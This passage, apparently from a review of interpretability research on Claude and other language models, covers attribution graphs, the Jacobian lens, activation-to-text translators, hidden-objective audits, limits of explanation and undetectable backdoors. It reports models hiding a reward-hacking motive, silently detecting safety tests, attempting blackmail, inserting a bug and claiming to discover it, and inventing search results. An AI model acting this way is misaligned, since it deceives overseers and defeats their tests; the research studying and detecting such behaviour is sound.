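Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the middle step affects the answer.

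In another test, the model had to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model produces one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line that led up to "habit" instead. The same kind of change had no effect at any other position. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the list of features is incomplete.

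Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. When asked how it got there, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, so the model's account was wrong.

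The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text with no written sum, such as an academic citation whose year the model had to predict. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The work has become quicker, though. When the method succeeds, a trained person usually gets the overall picture within an hour or two, but checking it takes longer.

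### A workspace of unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied larger and newer Claude models with a simpler tool. They took their idea from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel, and only a little of their output enters a workspace that all of them can use. According to the theory, people can report and reason deliberately about only what is in the workspace. The researchers looked for something similar in language models and took no position on whether a model experiences anything.

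Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is built from slopes, like training. Suppose an activation h in a middle layer changes slightly. The activations in the last layer then change too, at the current word and at every later one. A table of slopes, called a Jacobian, records by how much. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gave them one fixed table J for each layer. The model already has a table W that turns its final activation into a score for every word it knows. Apart from some rescaling, the lens is

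scores = W × J × h

The words with the highest scores are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

The averaging is meant to separate a concept from its use in one text. An activation for France might push the model towards "Paris" in a question about capitals and towards "French" in a question about languages. Over many texts, these effects should largely cancel, leaving a general tendency to say "France".

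For example, one prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. Each word has its own direction, so the researchers could swap "spider" for "ant". If the activation's strength were, say, 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant", they would change these to 0 and 3 and leave everything else alone. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping words gave the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

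The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 a few layers later, and 49 only near the end.

About 25 of these lens words are meaningfully active at a time, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. But they strongly affect what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They then split its representation of each item into a part built from lens words, which held only 6% to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping in another item's lens-word part put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with equal strength.

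### What the model does without the workspace

The other nine-tenths of the variation isn't idle. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens words while it read the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
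| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently has more than one representation of the language, and uses the one in the workspace only for some tasks. In a similar experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, even though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines.

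The researchers also deleted the ten strongest lens words at every position, except those the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step. It hardly changed on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

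All this is good evidence that the workspace affects what the model does, since most of it comes from changing the model rather than from reading it. The lens still misses a lot. It can name only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It produces a list with no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" can appear together with nothing to show how they are related. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in later layers some make no sense to anyone. Researchers also can't predict which tasks will use the workspace.

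In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who developed the brain theory behind the study, comment on it. They questioned Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the work was under way, and the study's report changed partly in response.

### Turning activations into sentences

Sentences are easier to read than lists of words or attribution graphs, so several methods use a language model to translate activations into ordinary text. One inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model itself describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers.

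*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the method uses three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second learns to turn an activation into text, and the third learns to turn the text back into an activation. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. A sparse autoencoder also converts an activation into another form and back, but it uses a list of features where this method uses a paragraph of text.

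When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a rhyming couplet to complete, the method produced text describing a plan to end on "rabbit". The Jacobian lens also showed a planned rhyme in Sonnet 4.5, and replacing it with another changed earlier words in the line. Three quite different methods have now found planning in three Claude models, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one method, although all three methods come from the same company.

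The main danger is that the translator makes things up. In one case it wrote that the model had been reading the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the transcript. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the transcript, but an invented motive can't be checked that way. The training score doesn't prevent such inventions, because it measures whether the third copy can rebuild the activation, and a false sentence can help with that as long as the two copies treat it the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many explanations and try to confirm them by other methods.

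The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so people can run it on far more text. It also leaves less room for made-up details, because it doesn't use a second model to write sentences.

### Looking for a planted motive

Researchers can test whether any of this helps people catch a dangerous model by planting a flaw in a model and asking others to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model that the programs grading its answers in training reward odd choices, such as including chocolate in recipes. The model learned to make these choices to get higher scores and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated without knowing what the flaw was. The three teams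 with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

The successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so their success may not be due to the internals alone. Anthropic says the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by leading the auditor back to the documents that had taught the model its motive. In a real case, such documents might be extremely rare in the training data, or there might be no particular documents to find.

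Anthropic therefore repeated the game without the training data, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits that all came from a single planted motive. An auditor won by naming that motive. Auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time with the activation-to-text method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

That is a large improvement, but a failed search is still weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and an audit finds 15% of these with no false alarms. Of the 985 models that pass, 85 still have the motive, so passing lowers the chance that a model has one only from 10% to 8.6%. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned that when a search using attribution graphs finds nothing, it should change our minds very little.

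The Jacobian lens gave a more consistent signal on a model with the same kind of motive. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to questions like 17 times 23, and never showed them in a normal model. But the researchers knew which words to look for. The tests also rely heavily on one kind of planted flaw, and training may have tied that flaw to the model's behaviour more crudely than a motive that arose by itself. In Lindsey and colleagues' version, for example, features for the graders' biases were active in every conversation.

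### What companies found before release

Developers usually monitor a model by reading its answers and any reasoning it writes down. But as Lindsey and colleagues point out, written reasoning often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. This makes evidence from inside the model more valuable.

Much of what internal analysis has added concerns whether models recognise safety tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. A model that recognises the test may behave well only because it is being tested. Translations of Claude's activations suggested that it often suspected a test without saying so. This happened 16% of the time on a test of whether it would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files, and it never mentioned the suspicion. The figure was 26% on a standard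 set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations.

To reduce Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, Gurnee and colleagues deleted its directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" in six versions of the blackmail test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. In the other runs it still declined, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Deleting directions also disturbs a model in other ways, so the 7% isn't an estimate of what it would do in real life, but the original score of zero had made the model look safer than it was.

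Internal analysis can also help distinguish mistakes from deception. During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before any such word appeared in its text. In a transcript from the system card (the published safety report) for Opus 4.5, the model ignored alarming search results and reported invented ones. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so it had apparently taken them for an attack.

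An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's translations helped researchers find the training data responsible. The company also used the method to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. These are a developer's reports about its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the weights. They can, however, try both methods on open models through demonstrations hosted by Neuronpedia.

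### Should researchers aim to understand everything?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, much as a doctor uses a brain scan. He argued that people can't rule out deception in a system they can't see into, and that very capable systems might arrive before interpretability is ready. By late 2026 the evidence was some way short of his goal. An auditor found the planted motive at most 15% of the time, though naming a single motive behind dozens of habits is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

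In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to explain models mechanism by mechanism is misguided. They wrote that complex systems such as brains and the weather don't reduce to a few simple parts, and that we should not expect to compress terabytes of model into an explanation one person can hold in their head. They also pointed out that years of this work had produced few practical results. They prefer to study large patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and to control models through those patterns.

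Some findings about Claude support Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent result was how complicated the model is, even on simple prompts, and that a faithful description would need an overwhelmingly large graph. The workspace study complicates the argument, because a few dozen words explain much of the model's reasoning, but not all of it. Still, reading a layer as a list of words is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to tracing every connection.

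Neel Nanda, who had led the work on the network that adds modulo 113, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a milder conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal. It now starts from a particular safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. The team changed its approach partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, and partly because models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour, so researchers could test directly whether a method helped.

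Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on models whose weights are mostly zero, defended the more ambitious approach in the same month. He argued that understanding a program lets someone find the cause of a bug, instead of patching one symptom after another as they must when they see only its behaviour. He also thinks the approach offers a clear way to measure progress, because researchers can check whether a small circuit can do the task alone.

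The two positions disagree mostly about timing. If dangerous models are a few years away, a tool that catches some problems now is more useful than a theory that may arrive too late. But a simple detector works best on problems someone has thought of, and a model might have others. The work on Claude gives some support to both positions. Researchers can detect that Opus 4.6 classifies a situation as a possible test without fully explaining the model. But they found the addition method only because they were tracing mechanisms without knowing what they would find.

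In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that networks aren't too complex to explain. He reasons that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to explain. He also responds to the claim that interpretability has improved nothing by listing cases in which studying a network led to a better one. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for inspecting image networks to design one that beat the best of its time.

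Potts almost entirely concedes one objection to interpretability, writing that he still had no safety success story to point to. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without examining its activations. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

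### Has understanding made models safer?

Two more examples have appeared since Potts wrote that. Reading activations helped people find the cause of the language fault in Opus 4.6, though the fault was a nuisance rather than a danger. The workspace study also led to a new way of training. If a model reasons with words it might say later, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruptions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest reflections when interrupted mid-task. They then tested it, without interruptions, on reporting work in which an agent had fabricated a bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they deleted the directions for words about ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked in the way they expected.

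That evidence comes from one small model and one laboratory. In a survey published in November 2026, Barez and colleagues give a cautious answer to whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think that knowledge of a model's insides can support monitoring and control, and that behavioural tests alone can miss failures such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they say it isn't clear that today's methods are suitable or sufficient for those failures. They treat interpretability as one method among many, and say one of its risks is false confidence in a partial or mistaken explanation.

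## Are there limits to understanding that no method can remove?

Today's methods leave most of a large model unexplained, but researchers may invent better ones. Three arguments for limits to understanding are meant to apply to every possible method. They concern the length of an explanation, the work needed to find one, and the possibility that someone has deliberately hidden part of what a network does.

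### When the shortest description is the thing itself

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that a network of simple on-off neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. John von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), asked how long such a description might have to be.

Von Neumann's example was recognising triangles. It is easy to say how to recognise one with straight sides, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps, or suggested only by shading, and covering each case makes the description longer. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of the general ability to see that two things look alike. Von Neumann thought nobody could say whether describing this ability would take thousands of volumes, millions, or more. He suggested that its simplest description might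 be the wiring of the visual brain itself, but he still thought that people needed a new logical theory of such systems.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, makes the suggestion more precise. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain nearly the whole record. If von Neumann was right, the visual brain is more like the coin tosses than the zeros. Nobody can settle this by computing the brain's Kolmogorov complexity, because no general method finds the shortest program. Whatever program has been found, a shorter one that is still running may eventually produce the same object.

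*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes a similar case about trained networks. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. The paper compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have tried for centuries to reduce Go to rules, but however many they write down, the ones they leave out still matter.

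Lillicrap and Kording think that most of the world, like Go, can't be captured in a short description. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that uses them has to store them, along with similar facts about tens of thousands of other kinds of object. A short summary of such a system would therefore perform the same tasks badly. They conclude that people should study how networks learn, since the architecture, the loss and the learning rule all have short descriptions, even if the training data don't.

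Their Go example shows a problem with using length alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game in 2017 entirely by playing against itself. A program containing the rules, the learning code and the random starting numbers could in principle reproduce every one of its weights, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is small. But that program takes an enormous amount of computing to run and doesn't explain why the network prefers one move to another. A useful explanation has to be short and also quick to apply. (For a network trained on text, the program would also have to contain the text, so it wouldn't be short either.)

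### Leaving things out

One reply is that an explanation can omit detail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network already has one complete explanation, which is a list of all the arithmetic it does on an input. The list proves that the input leads to that output, but it is too long for anyone to learn much from it.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough summary of the brain can be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements. But they doubt that anyone will find measures that summarise a brain in the way that temperature and pressure summarise a gas. Those two numbers work well for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and still show the effects of something that happened when the animal was young. Lillicrap and Kording argue that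 a summary that could do what the brain does would have to include what the brain has learned.

That seems right, but an explanation of a network doesn't have to be able to do the network's job. Anyone can learn in a minute how a large dictionary is arranged and then look up any word, without being able to recite the entries or derive them from a principle. A network's knowledge of balloons may likewise be a long list with a short mechanism for looking things up in it. Networks also learn more than lists. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights, but a formula with five cosines describes most of what it does. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), when a network suddenly goes from memorising to generalising, its description typically gets shorter.

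Understanding a network part by part works only if the parts make sense separately, which researchers have to check each time. It also gives little help to someone who needs to be sure that a network contains nothing dangerous, because that requires a fast way to search. At 16 bits each, 100 billion weights take up as much space as about 67 million pages of text, which would take 127 years to read at a page a minute without sleep.

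### How hard it is to find a circuit

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof builds on Turing's result that no test can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a test for whether a program ever prints "yes". They could take any program Q and write a new one that runs Q silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when Q stops, so they could use the test to find out whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

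Rice's theorem relies on the possibility that a program runs forever. A network with a fixed-size input always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 texts of 1,000 words, which is too many to test, so researchers have to use the network's structure instead.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard that is for plain layered networks, treating a circuit as a set of neurons. These are some of their results:

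| What to find | For a given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer alone | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer | Intractable | Intractable |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every circuit able to give the answer | Intractable | Intractable |
| A circuit of any size that gives the answer alone, and one neuron it can't do without | Feasible | Unknown |
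| Whether removing neurons from a chosen group can change the answer | Feasible if the group is small | Feasible if the network also has few inputs |

"Intractable" here means at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of training Blum and Rivest's three-neuron network. Finding a small set of activations to patch is also intractable. These problems are no easier in general for shallow networks, and for several of them even approximating the smallest answer is intractable. There is, however, a fast way to find neurons that respond to every example in one set and to none in another.

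The problem in the fourth row is feasible because one can delete neurons one at a time until the answer changes. The neurons left just before that point form a working circuit, and this circuit needs the last neuron deleted. In a network of 1,000 neurons this takes at most 1,000 runs, whereas testing every set of 20 neurons would take about 3 × 10^41.

Deleting neurons one at a time until no more can be removed may leave a circuit far larger than the smallest one. Suppose a network still gives the same answer as long as it has either neuron 3 or both neurons 1 and 2. Someone who deletes neuron 3 first then has to keep neurons 1 and 2, even though neuron 3 alone would have been enough. Adolfi and colleagues say that a well-known automated method, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works much like this. They think this explains why the method often finds useful circuits that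 contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder than finding one for a single input, because even checking a proposed circuit takes too long. For a single input, a researcher can check a circuit by running it, and can translate the search into a standard logic problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice.

### Do the worst cases matter?

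These results concern the worst possible networks. Someone can build a network for any behaviour they can fully describe, so they can build one that encodes a difficult puzzle. Finding that network's smallest circuit then means solving the puzzle. Developers don't train networks to encode such puzzles. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the same reply to the theorem that training is intractable.

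Adolfi and colleagues agree that trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods give inconsistent results. That evidence is fairly weak, since two methods can disagree simply because a network contains many working circuits, as the small XOR network does with 85.

People also rarely need the smallest circuit. One with a few extra neurons may explain a behaviour just as well, and developers can train networks with fewer connections to make circuits easier to find. Still, the results make it unlikely that anyone will find a fast method that works on every network and guarantees that no small set of changes would bring out an unwanted behaviour.

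### Behaviour that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can plant one in a network so that nobody without the secret can efficiently distinguish the network from one trained honestly. One version of the result holds for inspectors who can only run the network on inputs they choose. A stronger version holds even if they can also read every weight and all the training data, but it covers only certain simple kinds of network.

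Both versions rely on common cryptographic assumptions that some problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Password checking is a rough analogy. A website can check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it, so someone who reads all the site's files still can't work out the password, though they can see that the site checks passwords. In the stronger version of the theorem, inspectors can't even tell that anything is hidden.

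The proof covers typical networks of the kind it describes, so it can't be dismissed as a result about worst cases. It also applies to every efficient method, so an AI inspector would do no better than a human one.

Ordinary training probably couldn't produce such a network by accident. The proof requires someone to choose a secret and use it to build the network, and gradient descent practically never learns functions built from ciphers. Nobody has proved that training can't produce such hidden behaviour, but there is no known reason why it would.

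The remaining case is networks that someone has tampered with on purpose. The theorem limits the detection of backdoors, but people may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that for some simple tasks one can remove a backdoor's effects without finding out whether the model had one. No comparable result exists for large language models.

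Hiding behaviour in a model usually doesn't require cryptography. A developer can train the model on a few poisoned examples so that it responds to a trigger nobody thinks to test. There is no proof that such a trigger is undetectable, so better tools could expose it.

### Estimating what a network does without explaining it

If people can't always get an explanation they can read, they might settle for a reliable estimate of how often a network misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, is trying to get such estimates from what it calls heuristic arguments. To make one, researchers first estimate as if the parts of a computation were unrelated, then correct the estimate whenever they find a connection between them.

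Suppose a network does something harmful only when neurons A and B are both active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If they are unrelated, both are active on one input in a million, and 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the harmful behavior. But if the weights show that both neurons receive the same signal, so that B is active on half the inputs that activate A, the estimate of how often both are active rises to one input in 2,000. The argument for this estimate doesn't require knowing what A or B stands for, and it can be far too long for a person to read, provided a computer can handle it.

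Unlike a proof, such an argument doesn't have to allow for every unexplained effect pushing in the same direction, a requirement that ruined the guarantees for small transformers. But it can be wrong if it misses a connection.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested estimates of this kind on small language models in a paper presented in 2025. They tried to predict how often a model would choose a particular word, with a probability as low as one in a billion. Methods that used the model's internal activations did better than random testing. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the word did better still, which is mildly disappointing for anyone hoping to avoid such searches.

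In 2025 the center also published a conjecture, still unproven, that bears on whether some behaviour has no explanation. It concerns random reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits. About a million strings of 30 bits end in ten zeros, and if a circuit scrambles these at random, about 1,024 of the results should also end in ten zeros. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. According to the conjecture, every circuit where this happens has a short piece of evidence that a fast program can check, while at least 99% of random circuits have no evidence that would pass. If that is true, the coincidence always has a reason, though finding it might still take too long.

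The work is also hard in practice. In 2026 the center released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. Despite a lot of effort, they had not fully understood another with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Language models that read weights

Lillicrap and Kording also considered whether a future AI could understand a network that people can't. In an early test reported in November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks as text and asked what each network did. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra correctly identified which of three image generators drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles, but it described the filled shapes as outlines.

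In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated some of the tests in three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game that a network played in 12 out of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because each weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the game board, and a person can see much the same thing in a simple heat map of those weights. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on new games. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player hits a mole by standing on it and choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and "do nothing" as an action to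 avoid.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, mostly from single runs on image networks with about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. But it mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs in a network trained on a well-known set of pictures, Claude correctly found which outputs belonged together. It then named them in the usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs were all wrong. So Claude calculated some things from the weights but filled in the meanings from memory.

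Claude had no calculator or code in these tests, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. Network size seems to matter. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457.

Writing networks is another test of understanding. Lillicrap and Kording suggested that if people had a good language for describing trained networks, they could write a powerful one without training it. Astra can now write networks this way for simple games. One of its networks for the game Breakout uses only 815 of 20,486 weights. Astra and Claude could both translate it into ordinary code that made the same move in all 49,189 positions tested, though the network began as a strategy with a few rules.

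Recognising handwritten digits has no such short strategy, and the networks Astra wrote for this task were right only about 50% of the time. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit scores 82%, and a trained network of the same design as Astra's scores 97%. Astra wrote the networks without seeing the pictures, which makes the test harder than it would be for someone who had studied a trained network. Still, we would expect this gap from Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

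For safety, the most relevant test is whether a language model can spot a bad network. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a trigger. They told Astra only that one of the two was poisoned, and asked which:

| Hidden fault | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Poison throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poison added after training | 7 of 10 |
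| A malicious persona, such as a constant liar | 23 of 32 |
| A backdoor that inserts malicious links or refuses to help | 30 of 64 |

In the last two rows, Astra had to choose between two sets of changes to a larger model. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about one time in six, and at least 23 of 32 about one time in 100. Astra never identified the trigger or described what the bad model did, even when it chose correctly. Its evidence in the first test was that some rarely used symbols had been trained in one model but not the other. That difference probably came from the gibberish rather than the trigger.

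These networks are also thousands of times smaller than Astra. In the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez said that Astra could probably do this only because it had been trained on people's earlier experiments.

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra which of two models had been trained to flatter its users. Given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts. When they let it write prompts and see which words each model attended to, it chose correctly for all three pairs they tried.
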